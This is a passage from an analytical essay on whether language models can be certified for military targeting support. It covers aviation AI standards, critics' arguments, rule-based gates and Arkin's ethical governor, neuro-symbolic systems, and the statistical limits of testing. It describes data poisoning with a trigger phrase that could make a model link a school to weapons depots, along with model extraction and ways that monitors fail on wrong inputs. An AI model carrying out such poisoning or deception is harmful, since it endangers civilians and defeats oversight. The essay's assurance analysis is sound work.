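Aviation engineers have known about these gaps for some time. SAE International and EUROCAE, two standards bodies, formed a joint committee on AI in 2019. Its first document, SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, analyzes how and why existing standards "cannot be reliably used" for AI. The committee has since been drafting a new standard, which it described to the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). At that time it aimed to publish the standard in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists it as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026.

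The draft allows only a narrow class of learned systems. Developers must train the model by supervised learning, using examples labelled with the right answer, and it must stop learning before it goes into service. For example, a network that spots other aircraft in camera images could qualify.

The draft also requires designers to first assess what would happen if the function failed, and they can't use the standard if the result calls for a level above C. In civil aviation, levels A and B cover the failures that could kill people. The committee has left reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results and penalizing bad ones, for a second issue. EUROCAE expects to have a gap analysis on the subject by June 2027. The first issue also leaves out information security and human factors.

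A general-purpose language model falls outside the scope of the first issue for several reasons. Developers usually add reinforcement learning after training the model to predict the next token, although that first stage could be described as supervised learning because the text supplies the right answer. Targeting errors can also kill, which by analogy puts the function well above level C. The subjects that the first issue omits include two of the main worries about targeting software, that enemies will tamper with it and that analysts will trust it too much.

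Still, the draft doesn't prove that nobody could ever certify such a model. It concerns aircraft and air traffic control, and the committee told the FAA that it wanted an "incremental and cautious" approach to a new technology, which is a reason to start with easy cases. Research above the draft's ceiling has already begun. The FAA's *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (2026) concerns a learned system at the strictest level. But lining up an aircraft with a runway is one task with a definite right answer, while a general-purpose model has no single task and no definite right answer.

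### What general-purpose models add

Khlaaf and West compare the problem with type certification, in which a regulator approves a particular aircraft design against particular requirements. No regulator tests vehicles in general. They therefore object when developers offer scores on puzzles and other generic tasks as evidence that a model is fit to choose targets. They also object to red-teaming, in which testers probe a model for harmful outputs, because whether an output is harmful depends on the context, which testers often haven't specified. They criticise Task Force Lima, which the Pentagon set up to study generative AI, for relying on evaluations of general capability. A force can meet much of this objection by accrediting a model for one use at a time, as the former intelligence official writing in The Cipher Brief proposed.

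The training data are harder to review. Khlaaf, West and Whittaker (2024) argue in *Mind the Gap* that the data provide an AI system's underlying specification, since they shape what it does. If so, a reviewer should examine the data to learn what a model was built to do. She can do this with a few hundred thousand labelled images, for example by checking whether any show clinics. But much of a commercial language model's training text comes from the internet, and the supplier may not let her see it. She can't find out how much of it was in the dialect the force intercepts, or how much was wrong.

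In the Democracy Now! interview, Khlaaf describes a case from an Associated Press investigation. A language model that the Israeli military used to translate intercepted Arabic mistranslated a word for "payment" as "payload", which put people on a target list. Someone caught the mistake. Otherwise the next program in the chain would have received the translation as a fact. Khlaaf stresses that targeting software is a series of such programs, each building on the last. If four programs were each right 95 percent of the time, and their errors were independent, all four would be right only about 81 percent of the time.

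Enemies can also teach a model false associations through data poisoning, which means publishing text where developers are likely to collect it for training. An attacker might tie a rare phrase to weapons depots, then arrange for that phrase to appear in reports about a school. The model would behave normally in every test that didn't contain the phrase. Boulanin (2025), in *The Risks of Integrating Generative AI into Weapon Systems*, expects military buyers to demand guarantees that they could detect such attempts or that the attempts wouldn't matter. He also thinks they will want models trained on military data, which is slow to prepare because the people who label it would probably need security clearance and perhaps military expertise.

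Khlaaf and colleagues add that the public can use the commercial models that military versions are built on. An enemy can query the public version as often as it likes, and research has shown that people can extract a model's training data and copy its behaviour by querying it. The enemy could also practise its deceptions on the public version before trying them on the military system.

An attacker may find it easier to corrupt the data that a system reads in use. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Data Is the Target* describes how the US military nearly boarded a Chinese commercial ship after an AI system with access to signals intelligence and open sources led analysts to believe that the ship was carrying nuclear components to Iran. The article doesn't claim that anyone had planted the information, but the case shows that a bad conclusion can bring a force close to military action. Rule-based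 systems share this weakness, since anyone who can alter the no-strike list can defeat the rules. However, a force can control who edits an authoritative database more easily than who posts on the internet.

Any freeze would also be short if the Pentagon keeps to its 30-day target for new models. How a model is used can change even if the model doesn't. In *Designing Lawful Military AI*, Assaad and Dorsey (2025) point out that Project Maven began as a tool for analysing video and became a targeting tool after operators experimented with it. They call this "intention creep" and think it should trigger a new legal review.

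### What the critics would prohibit

These critics disagree about what should be done. The AI Now Institute's *Safety and War* makes the broadest proposal. It finds strong evidence for a moratorium on military uses of AI "until and unless" rigorous evidence provides enough assurance, which on its face covers computer vision as well as language models. Khlaaf and West instead want general-purpose models to meet the risk thresholds that apply to other defence systems, and would presumably accept one that did. *Mind the Gap* makes the narrowest proposal, concluding that it may be necessary to separate military AI from commercial general-purpose models. That leaves room for models that a force builds for one purpose from data it controls.

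In a statement about the companies' negotiations with the Pentagon in 2026, Khlaaf argues that if Anthropic considers its models too unreliable for autonomous weapons, they must be too unreliable for decision support as well. This follows only if the human check adds very little. She writes that generative models are often about 50 percent accurate, and in the interview she says 30 to 60 percent, but she doesn't name a task for either figure. She also argues that nobody can evaluate a system in the abstract. By that standard, a general accuracy rate can't show that a model is unfit for sorting vehicle reports, just as a high benchmark score can't show that it is fit. Her argument about missing design evidence doesn't depend on these figures.

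Boulanin, who directs research on AI governance at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, treats the matter as a risk assessment, in which a state can accept a risk, avoid it or reduce it. He rules out acceptance because of the known limits of the technology. Avoidance would mean a pause until researchers can measure reliability properly. He grants that one could call this reasonable but sets it aside because the US, China and Russia would reject a pause and wouldn't trust each other to keep one. So he chooses reduction for political reasons, and he writes that current generative AI falls short of what militaries demand of critical software in weapons.

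Boulanin would allow a system only for a well-defined use, and only if it is thoroughly tested for that use and validated again after every significant update. He also endorses a rule against using a weapon whose effects its users can't anticipate and control. He expects generative models to spread first in maintenance, logistics and intelligence analysis. Their use in intelligence analysis fits awkwardly with his caution, because an intelligence summary may be the reason a building becomes a target.

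Assaad, an engineer, and Dorsey, a lawyer, accept that AI is now a permanent part of warfare and don't propose a moratorium. They would allow decision-support systems that developers build lawfully from the start. Developers would identify the legal obligations while planning a system, include explainability and auditability in its design, test it for its purpose, and train its operators in both the technology and the law. Assaad and Dorsey think older systems engineering still works for AI, but they would amend its testing methods.

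They say militaries should reject any system that can't support lawful use. They also call black-box models "ill-suited for military decision-making" if nobody can interrogate their reasoning, though they don't explicitly apply this to language models. Almost every current language model passes this test if interrogation only means asking the model for its reasons. If those reasons must be the ones that produced the output, it is doubtful that any current model passes.

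### Nobody fully specifies a complex system

Defenders of generative models can reply that this argument holds the models to a standard that nothing else meets. The law protects buildings that are not on any list, and a hospital can lose its protection if fighters use it for attacks. No set of written rules captures all of this, and no test programme covers every case. The Military Aviation Authority considers it infeasible to test AI in all foreseeable conditions, and says the same of complex conventional software. But it adds that such testing is "no substitute for appropriate development assurance". Engineers can also examine the design of conventional software, whereas with a language model they must rely mostly on more tests.

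The reply weakens the demand for tracing to code. The SAE and EUROCAE committee has dropped that demand for narrow learned systems and now relies on requirements for data, performance and process. So the lack of readable code isn't enough reason to refuse a model. The missing boundaries matter more, because a performance requirement helps little unless engineers can say what the inputs will be, what counts as a right answer and where the training data came from. A frozen model that only turns observers' sentences into forms comes much closer to meeting these conditions than a general-purpose assistant, although the origin of its initial training data is still unknown.

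The Military Aviation Authority is also open to the supporters' comparison with human staffs. Where AI replaces human decision-making, the Authority wants developers to consider the existing performance targets, and suggests that matching them overall may be appropriate. Khlaaf and West reject average human performance as a threshold because AI fails in different and less predictable ways. I think their reason supports only the weaker conclusion that an average isn't enough. Ten analysts who each misread 2 percent of reports will usually misread different ones, and a colleague may notice, but ten units using the same model may all misread the same word on the same day. A fair comparison would need to count these shared errors as well as the average.

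Engineers can also move the safety requirement out of the model. The Military Aviation Authority recommends fixed models, with safety monitors built by traditional methods to limit what the whole system can do. For the clinic, a monitor could filter targets by the coordinates of listed sites instead of their names. It would block those sites however badly the model performed, unless the model had copied the target's coordinates wrongly from a report. The monitor would then check the wrong place.

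A monitor can't protect a clinic that is missing from the list. Suppose three reports mention patients queuing outside an unlisted house. A language model might well connect them when a tired analyst wouldn't, which would be a real benefit. But if the safety case depends on the model making that connection, the certifier has little besides trial results to go on. The alternative is to require an analyst to look for such signs every time and to leave any the model finds out of the safety case. That would be easier to certify, but it would give up much of the speed the force wanted from the model.

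## The case for rule-based decision systems

A monitor that blocks strikes near listed sites is a small rule-based system. Supporters of such systems would give written rules a much larger role in targeting. Some would exclude language models from targeting entirely, while others would let a model read reports and draft text as long as rules determine what goes forward. They argue that a commander can read and approve a rule, but can't do the same with a model's weights.

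### What people can do with a written rule

A rule-based system might contain the rule "block any target within 100 metres of a site on the no-strike list". A lawyer who knows nothing about programming can read it and object that 100 metres is too little for a large bomb. The commander can change the distance or approve the rule as written. Engineers can test the rule separately, and if the force later changes the distance to 150 metres, every headquarters running the program applies the new distance from that day. After a strike, an investigator can look up which version was in use, who approved it and what distance the program calculated.

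A commander could also put that sentence in a language model's prompt, and the model would probably follow it most of the time. But if it sometimes didn't, nobody could find a faulty line to correct. According to DARPA's *Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (ANSR)* (2022), a call for proposals from the Pentagon's advanced research agency, developers can repair a defect in a learned system only by retraining the system, which may not work.

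Armed forces already rely on written doctrine, and an officer can find out who wrote a passage, who approved it and when it was last revised. In *From aye, aye to AI*, John Harvey, a retired Australian air marshal with a doctorate in computer science, compares doctrine to an expert system, an older kind of rule-based program. By contrast, he points out, nobody can say which sources shaped a language model's recommendation.

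*Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA)* (Grosof, 2026) describes a pilot project in which a rule-based program checked compliance with a Federal Reserve regulation on banks' dealings with their affiliates. The program was about 1,000 times faster than existing practice, which was essentially manual, and raised about a hundredth as many false alarms. It also produced a proof for each answer that a compliance officer could read. The performance figures are rough and come from one of the people who built the program. Banking also suits rules unusually well because the regulation is already written down and the transactions arrive as records, whereas a decision to use force may depend on much less structured information, such as an observer's report of a pickup truck near a clinic.

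### A gate with four rules

A gate is a program that receives a proposal and either passes it on or blocks it. Suppose a language model proposes targets, and every proposal has to go through a gate before it reaches the commander. With each proposal the gate receives four facts: the distance $d$ in metres to the nearest site on the no-strike list, whether the target is inside the approved area ($a = 1$ if it is), the number $s$ of independent sources that identify it as military, and the minutes $t$ since the last sighting. The rules, invented for this example, are:

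1. Block the proposal if the target is within 100 metres of a listed site.
2. Block it if the target is outside the area the commander has approved.
3. Block it if fewer than two independent sources identify the target as military.
4. Block it if the last sighting was more than 30 minutes ago.

The gate also blocks any proposal with a missing fact, and passes everything else to the commander. In symbols:

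$$\text{pass} \iff (d > 100) \land (a = 1) \land (s \geq 2) \land (t \leq 30)$$

Now suppose that the facts are true and that the target really is within 100 metres of a listed site. Then $d$ is at most 100, the first condition fails, and the gate blocks the proposal. The same argument works for the other three rules. It covers every proposal the model could ever make, including those that no tester thought of, because no step in it depends on how the model behaves. So the gate is certain to block a forbidden output if the facts given to it are true. (The programmers must also have coded the rules correctly and left no way round the gate.)

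The gate is also easy to test. Each of its four conditions either holds or doesn't, which gives 16 combinations, and an engineer could run them all in a morning. Because the rules can only block proposals, adding a fifth could never release one that the first four would have stopped, so a commander could add a prohibition after an accident without weakening the others. But adding an exception to rule 1, such as "unless fighters are using the site for attacks", would let through some proposals that the gate used to block, and the lawyer would have to review the whole set again.

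For the pickup 60 metres from the clinic, the gate blocks the proposal and records rule 1 as the reason. But if a language model fills in the facts from the observer's report and writes 600 instead of 60, the proposal may pass, with all four rules logged as satisfied. Suppose that 50 proposals a day concern vehicles within 100 metres of a listed site, and that in 2 percent of these the model gives a distance above 100 metres. If the other three rules don't block them, about one forbidden proposal a day will reach the commander. Without the gate, all 50 would. The gate is very useful in this example, but its failure rate depends on the component that supplies the facts. A program that calculated the distance from the sensor's own coordinates would remove this error, but not errors in the sensor or the no-strike list.

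A wrong proposal can satisfy the rules even when the facts used to check it are true. If two sources mistake a farmer's truck for a military vehicle, it is still true that two sources identify it as military, and the truck could satisfy all four rules.

### The ethical governor

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, developed a well-known gate of this kind with US Army funding in the late 2000s. He called it an ethical governor, after the device that keeps a steam engine from running too fast. He designed it for armed robots, but a decision-support system could run the same checks before showing a target to a commander. Arkin's *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* starts from the hypothesis that intelligent robots could behave more ethically in battle than people currently do.

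The governor sits between the software that decides to attack and the hardware that would carry it out. It holds a list of constraints, each with a description in plain English, its origin in the laws of war or the rules of engagement, and a logical form that the program can evaluate. One constraint forbids an attack if the target has been identified and is close to a cultural landmark. Operators can change the rules of engagement for each mission, but two people must give permission to change a constraint that comes from the laws of war.

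The governor first checks every active prohibition. If any applies, it suppresses the attack and reports which one. Otherwise, it looks for a rule that requires an attack, such as an order to engage enemy convoys, and suppresses the attack if it finds none. This makes the governor stricter than the four-rule gate, which permits any attack that its rules fail to prohibit.

If an attack is both permitted and required, the governor searches the available weapons and release positions for the combination that causes the least collateral damage. A table then sets how much damage is acceptable based on the military need for the target, graded from 1 to 5. At grade 2, for instance, it permits low collateral damage but not medium or high.

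Arkin's team tested the governor in simulation. In one scenario, a drone found enemy soldiers attending a funeral inside an approved zone, and its control software ordered an attack. The governor blocked the attack because the funeral was in a cemetery, which counted as a cultural landmark. In another, a convoy had stopped between a hospital, an apartment building and a taxi. The governor found a place to drop a 500-pound bomb where it would spare both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi.

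The taxi scenario illustrates the benefit of readable rules. Someone had to decide how much civilian harm a small convoy was worth, and a lawyer can find that decision in a table and dispute it. Whether any table can capture this kind of legal judgement is a separate problem. But the scenarios are little evidence of how the governor would perform in a war, because the drone had already identified the enemy correctly in both, and the weapon data and the table were hypothetical. The designers listed accurate target identification as a major assumption. They gave the governor a way to handle doubt by attaching a confidence figure to each identification and setting a minimum for each mission, but this helps only if the figures are accurate.

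The Pentagon's view of the work is unclear. Arkin told Hyman, a science and technology writer, that researchers in his position hand in a project and "get little or no feedback". He mentioned a later version of the governor for health care in an interview with Robohub, a robotics website.

Other researchers are still working on drones that follow readable rules. In *Complex Autonomous UAV Task Execution and Decision-Making With s(CASP)* (2026), a logic program directs a drone in simulation. The program starts from a goal and works backwards through its rules to the facts that would support that goal, so the rules it used can explain what the drone did.

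### Taking the facts from trusted databases

A team at the US Army War College has proposed an "axiomatic" AI system in the college's online journal, War Room (2026). The system would take its facts from official sources instead of from a language model. It would treat these facts as axioms, which are statements that a logical system accepts without proof. The axioms would come from doctrine, technical manuals, logistics databases and the unit's current picture of friendly and enemy forces. The system would apply formal logic to them and produce planning documents that staff could trace to their sources.

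A planner might ask whether a battalion has enough fuel to reach a river 120 kilometres away. A rule-based system could look up the fuel on hand in the logistics database and each vehicle's consumption in the technical manual, then calculate the fuel needed and compare the two totals. If the battalion has 9,000 litres and needs 7,200, the answer is yes, and the planner can check both figures. A language model might give the same answer, but it might also take the consumption figure from an online discussion about a similar vehicle.

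The proposal addresses a real problem, since staffs spend hours copying figures between systems that don't connect and, when time is short, choose arbitrarily what to leave out. But it is a concept, and the team hasn't published any test figures. The team reports that even the most advanced language models fabricated material and mixed doctrine with commentary "in testing", but it doesn't name the models or give an error rate. It also argues that the concept is technically feasible because Onebrief, a planning-software company, is willing to take part and already works inside the Army's data environment. This may give the team access to the data, but it doesn't show that the system would work.

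Talking to a deployed language model doesn't change its weights because, as Harvey notes, a model is frozen when its training stops. One of the team's objections, that language models "evolve unpredictably through user interaction", is therefore wrong as stated. A model's outputs can still change from week to week, because the supplier may replace the model, the surrounding software may add notes from earlier conversations to the prompt, or the retrieved documents may differ. Sampling can also produce different answers to the same prompt. A force that runs its own copy can control all of these, so the objection supports strict control of versions and stored data more than it supports abandoning language models. An axiomatic system's answers would also change whenever someone updated a database, as its users would want.

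The promise to retrieve "facts rather than predictions" is also difficult to keep, because some of the stored entries are estimates. Someone can check the number of litres in a fuel store, but an entry such as "enemy company in the village, moderate confidence" is an analyst's judgement, and retrieving it word for word doesn't make it more certain. If the logic then treats that entry as an axiom, the system will present a guess as a proven conclusion. To avoid this, it would have to carry the source, age and confidence of every entry through each step.

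The team doesn't explain how a planner's question in English would become a formal query, or who would turn thousands of pages of doctrine into logic. A language model could do both, but the system would then contain the kind of model it was meant to replace.

### Limiting what a model may assert

Harvey proposes keeping the language model but surrounding it with a "governance envelope", a layer of deterministic (repeatable) software. This layer would restrict the claims the model can make, give official records precedence over its output, and mark the points where a person has to take responsibility for the decision. The rules would be outside the model, so the design wouldn't depend on the model having learned them. Harvey describes this as an unsolved design problem and doesn't specify how to build the envelope.

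Suppose a model summarises the report on the pickup and describes B7 as a disused warehouse. If the envelope had a rule that a building's status always comes from the authoritative database, it would replace "disused warehouse" with "clinic, no-strike list". Another rule could prevent a summary from becoming a nomination until a named officer had signed it.

A program can easily check a form with a field for the building's status, but it is hard to work out what a model has asserted in free text. The model might write that "medical staff appear to have left the area", which is not a definite claim about B7 but may lead an analyst to think the clinic has closed. A list of banned phrases would miss this. A second language model might catch it, but then part of the envelope would be opaque too, and nobody could prove that it worked. Harvey's idea is therefore most convincing where the model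 has to fill in fixed fields, but it gives much less protection for the long written summaries that make language models attractive to staffs.

### Letting a model read and rules decide

Many supporters of rules accept that they also need a trained model, because written rules are bad at interpreting images and ordinary language. DARPA (2022) described the older methods as ones that "can be assured but are not robust" to real-world uncertainties. It cited Cyc, a long-running attempt to write down common sense, which has tens of millions of rules but is still inadequate for many real tasks. Noever and Regian (2023), in *How Large Language Models Translate Raw Data into Expert Rules*, estimate that Cyc took 1,000 to 3,000 person-years of labour.

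DARPA started its ANSR programme to build "neuro-symbolic" systems, which combine neural networks with written logic. For the main test, it chose a drone that would scout a crowded city by itself and work out who was friendly, hostile or neutral. A person would still supervise any use of a weapon. DARPA wanted a tenfold improvement over existing systems, and it wanted performance to fall by less than 5 percent when evaluators changed the scene.

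In *NEUSIS* (2024), Cai, Rojas Cardenas and colleagues at Monash University gave a simulated drone five minutes to find particular cars, such as a red SUV, in a neighbourhood 500 metres square. Neural networks detected the cars and classified their colour and type. Another component combined the sightings, estimated how likely each was to be correct, and used written constraints to discard impossible ones, such as a car inside a wall. A rule-based planner chose the route and kept the drone out of forbidden zones. The system found 61.8 percent of the cars, compared with 29.6 percent for a baseline.

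The baseline also used a rule-based planner, so this doesn't show that rules beat neural networks. The better evidence comes from a version of the Monash system without the component that combined the sightings. That version found only 40.3 percent of the cars, so the component seems to have helped a lot. But adding it to a version with the baseline's planner made almost no difference.

The errors matter more for targeting. About 31 percent of the sightings the full system reported during the flights were wrong, as were about 40 percent of those in its final reports. If a rule gate treated those reports as facts, it would apply its rules correctly to many cars that weren't there or weren't the right ones. The planner that avoided the forbidden zones had an advantage because the researchers gave it an accurate map at the start.

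These flights were simulated, though DARPA planned live exercises at military sites for the programme's last phase. According to Forecast International's *Intelligent Partnership in War* (2025), ANSR's budget rose from $9.6 million in fiscal year 2023 to $19 million in 2025, then fell to $4 million for 2026, partly because the programme was probably close to completion. The drone mission also differs from the work of a headquarters. *Neuro-Symbolic AI for Military Applications* (2024) describes a system closer to that work, which generates and evaluates courses of action for commanders in a simulated battle.

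Joining a neural network to a readable program doesn't always make it more dependable. Richards, Yaros and colleagues (2025), in *On the Promise for Assurance of Differentiable Neurosymbolic Reasoning Paradigms*, compared such combinations with purely neural systems on tasks that included adding handwritten digits and identifying leaves. The combinations offered more assurance where the logic was known exactly, as in arithmetic, but not on every task. Some also learned shortcuts that made them easier for an attacker to fool than the neural systems, though they were just as accurate.

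A shortcut of this kind can arise when developers train the network only on whether the final answer is right. For example, if the task is to count how many images show a 3 or a 4, a network that reads every 3 as a 4 and every 4 as a 3 will still get every count right. In targeting, a network might learn to write "mounted gun" for any pickup on a particular road because that entry happened to lead to the right final decisions in training. The decision would then follow logically from a gun that was not in the report. A reviewer can catch this error by reading the middle step, provided that someone has labelled what was in each report. A force that wanted to rely on a hybrid system would therefore need to test the completed forms separately from the decisions.

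Noever and Regian use a language model earlier in the process, to draft if-then rules from manuals and other documents. A conventional expert system then runs the rules. In one of their examples, the system predicts whether a convoy can get supplies from one base to another, given the weather, terrain and available vehicles. This approach could greatly reduce the work of writing rules, and people can read every rule before anyone relies on it. But a reviewer reading 2,000 drafted rules will spot a wrong rule more easily than a missing one.

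### Inside or outside the model

Arkin and Harvey both restrain software with rules that sit outside it. DARPA's newer programme, CLARA, takes the opposite approach. Grosof, who runs it, wants guardrails "built into models, not tacked on outside", such as one against targeting something too close to a school bus. CLARA is seeking systems that provide automatic proofs with their answers and make errors no more often than the best existing systems. At its information session in February 2026, the programme was still inviting proposals and had no results.

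The argument for building rules into the model is that it would then make fewer forbidden proposals. An outside gate can only block them, so if the model keeps proposing forbidden targets, the staff get little useful work out of the system. DARPA's *ANSR* page similarly says that often falling back on safety measures keeps autonomous systems in general safe but compromises the mission. A commander who sees half of all proposals blocked may also be tempted to loosen the rules or switch the gate off.

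Building rules in is technically harder, partly because the model's facts are uncertain. If a system has to reason about 600 statements that may each be true or false, there are $2^{600}$ possible combinations, far too many to assign a probability to each. As an example of a remedy, Grosof splits the statements into 60 groups of ten and assumes that the groups don't affect each other, which leaves $60 \times 2^{10}$, or 61,440, probabilities to store. But this assumption can fail in war. If the enemy jams one radar, reports in several groups may go wrong together, and a proof that relied on the groups' independence would no longer apply.

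A force could also combine the two designs by training the model to respect the rules and still sending every proposal through a separate gate. The gate's proof would hold regardless of how the training turned out. Staff could also monitor the number of blocked proposals. If the gate normally blocks three a day and one morning blocks forty, they would have good reason to suspend the model and find out what has changed.

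## How much testing can show about a model's error rate

An engineer can prove that a gate with four written rules blocks every forbidden proposal as long as the facts it receives are true, but nobody can write such a proof for the language model that supplies those facts. A force can instead run the model on many reports, count the errors and estimate how often it will go wrong in use. The reliability of that estimate depends on the number of reports and on assumptions that are hard to satisfy in targeting.

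### The rule of three

Suppose a model gets any given report wrong with probability $p$, and testers run it on $n$ independent reports. The chance that it gets them all right is $(1-p)^n$. A long clean run is very unlikely if $p$ is large, so testers who see one can rule out large values of $p$. By convention, they rule out every value that would produce a clean run less than 5 percent of the time. The highest value left is the 95 percent upper limit:

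$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

(The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.) So 3,000 clean trials support the claim that a model gets fewer than 1 report in 1,000 wrong, and 30,000 support "fewer than 1 in 10,000". If each report leads to one nomination, the limits work out as follows:

| Clean trials | Upper limit on the error rate | Wrong nominations at 1,000 a day | Wrong nominations at 5,000 a day |
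|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10 a day | 50 a day |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 a day | 5 a day |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 every 10 days | 1 every 2 days |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 every 100 days | 1 every 20 days |

The model may be much better than its limit, but a certifier who has only the clean trials can't assume so. Testers would need about 5.5 million clean trials to support a claim of less than one wrong nomination a year at 5,000 nominations a day.

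A single error in 3,000 trials raises the limit to about 1 in 630. The supplier also can't simply submit a new version and repeat the test, because a model that gets 1 report in 1,000 wrong on average has a 5 percent chance of passing the 3,000-trial test by luck. If the supplier submits twelve such versions in a year, the chance that at least one passes is 46 percent. A certifier therefore needs to know about the failed attempts too.

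### The results from 1993

Engineers faced this problem long before language models. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. A single copy would run for about 1.1 million years, on average, before it failed. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take an average of about 114 years.

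Butler and Finelli used data from six programs to examine whether testers could save time by fixing each bug as they find it and extrapolating the improvement. Even if the trend held perfectly, finding the last bug that had to be fixed would alone take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) found in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that when a system has run without failure, an observer who started out knowing nothing about it should expect an even chance of failure before it has run for as long again. By the same reasoning, a model that has handled 3,000 reports correctly has an even chance of making an error in the next 3,000. That is three days' work at 1,000 reports a day, or about 14 hours' at 5,000 a day. Other evidence, such as knowledge of the design, can justify better odds, but a language model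 has no written design for the behaviour in question.

They also give figures from tests of a command-and-control system. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold, while the average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Testers tend to find the frequent faults early, so each later fix takes more testing and improves the system less.

According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing at its strictest level, but also states that such tests can hardly ever demonstrate extremely high reliability.

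These results may not apply to targeting software, which receives inputs much less often than flight-control software. A flight-control program may receive ten inputs a second, whereas a targeting tool might receive 1,000 reports a day, and testers could run a month's worth overnight. Butler and Finelli accept that testing can work for slow systems. A program that receives one input a day, tested at a tenth of a second per input, would need 1.3 years of testing instead of a million years.

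The required reliability may be lower too. Littlewood and Strigini observe that military systems often have laxer safety requirements than civil ones, because their users also need protection from the enemy. They add that a moderately dependable machine can reduce risk if it replaces people who often make mistakes. A supporter of fielding language models could make the same argument about replacing tired analysts. Testing can't support a claim of one error in a billion, but it could support a claim of one in 1,000 if the testers had 3,000 suitable cases, which are difficult to find.

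### Testing for a war that hasn't happened

The 3/n limit applies only if the test reports resemble those the model will get in use. Littlewood and Strigini wrote that a program has reliability only in a particular environment, and they knew of no method for converting a figure from one environment to another. Machine-learning researchers call a change in the inputs "distribution shift". Probasco and colleagues give the example of models that predicted shopping, traffic and supply chains well until the 2020 pandemic changed people's habits. They also warn against using a model built for one dialect of Arabic to judge public feeling across the Middle East.

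In war, the enemy changes the inputs on purpose. Suppose a model gets 1 in 1,000 ordinary reports wrong, but 50 in 1,000 reports that involve decoys. If 5 percent of the test reports involve decoys, testers will measure about 3.5 errors per 1,000. If the enemy then builds more decoys, and they turn up in 30 percent of reports, the error rate rises to about 16 per 1,000 without any change to the model.

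Even a fair sample of test reports contains few rare cases, so it can support only a loose limit on their error rate. If only 60 of 3,000 clean reports concerned a vehicle near a protected site, the limit on the error rate for that kind of report is 3/60, or 5 percent. The overall figure of 1 in 1,000 is therefore of very little use to a lawyer assessing reports about clinics.

Engineers can't know every load a bridge will carry, so they test it with a heavier load than they expect, since a bridge that holds 40 tonnes will also hold 20. Littlewood and Strigini explain that this doesn't work for software, which usually fails because of a particular, unobvious combination of inputs rather than an excessive load. Testers should include difficult reports, but a model that passes them may still fail on an easier one.

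### Errors that come in groups

The formula also requires independent trials. Good test cases are expensive, so a team might write 100 scenarios and reword each one 30 times. This produces 3,000 reports, but if the model handles every wording of a scenario the same way, the team has in effect run only 100 trials, and the limit is 3 percent instead of 0.1 percent. The true limit probably lies between the two.

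Independence also matters if a force has two models check each other to reduce errors. If each model misses 1 bad nomination in 1,000, and their misses are independent, both will miss only 1 in a million. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson that tested whether failures are independent in conventional software. Separate programmers wrote 27 versions of the same program, and the researchers ran each version on a million inputs. On average a version failed on 7 inputs in 10,000, but several versions failed on the same input far more often than independence would predict.

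Littlewood and Strigini give one reason why models tend to fail on the same inputs: some inputs are harder than others. An ambiguous report that misleads one model is likely to mislead the next. Models from different suppliers have probably also learned from much of the same text. To show that a pair of models misses fewer than one bad nomination in a million, testers would have to run the pair together on about 3 million bad nominations.

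### When nobody knows the right answer

To count a model's errors, testers need to know the right answers. Butler and Finelli point out that checking an answer often takes much longer than producing it. If a panel of analysts spends a total of one person-hour agreeing on the right answer for each report, 30,000 reports would keep 15 people busy for a year.

The panel will make mistakes too. If it gets 1 answer in 100 wrong, a perfect model will appear to make 30 errors in 3,000 reports. A worse problem is that a model trained on the same analysts' past judgements may repeat their mistakes, and the testers will mark those answers as correct.

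For some questions, testers have no known right answer to compare with the model's at the time. Whether a man with a rifle is a fighter or a shopkeeper guarding his stock may remain unknown even after a strike. Some uncertainty in forecasts of what the enemy will do next can never be removed. Probasco and colleagues compare this to tossing a fair coin, where someone can learn from many tosses that heads comes up half the time but still can't predict the next toss. Testers can check whether events that a model rates at 70 percent happen about 70 percent of the time, but they need many similar events, and there are rarely enough of these in a war.

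### Outputs that change

The count of clean trials restarts at zero with each new version of a model. A supplier may point out that its last five versions all passed. According to Littlewood and Strigini, after $n$ successes in $n$ attempts, an observer with no other knowledge should put the chance of another success at $(n+1)/(n+2)$, which is 6 in 7 for five versions. They also warn that a repair can introduce a fault worse than the old one.

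Testers can run each new version of the model on their old reports with fairly little effort. This works as long as the supplier hasn't trained the model on those reports and the war hasn't changed much since the analysts wrote them.

Small changes outside the model can also affect its outputs. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, found that one model's software inserted the current date into its instructions. When their test runs spanned two days, the outputs on different processors diverged for up to 37.6 percent of prompts. With a fixed date, those differences would not have appeared. A force that tests such a model in March and uses it in June will run it with a different date in its instructions than it had in testing.

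A model can give different outputs to the same prompt even with sampling switched off. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 article by the AI company Thinking Machines, describes a test in which researchers asked a model 1,000 times, with sampling off, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were the same for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 placed his birth in "Queens, New York" and 8 in "New York City".

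Rounding can cause a model to give different outputs for the same prompt. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the result. For example, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost to rounding, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A server handles several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the processor adds numbers. So an analyst's output can depend on how many other people are using the server. In a major attack the server would be at its busiest, and testers may never have tried it under that load.

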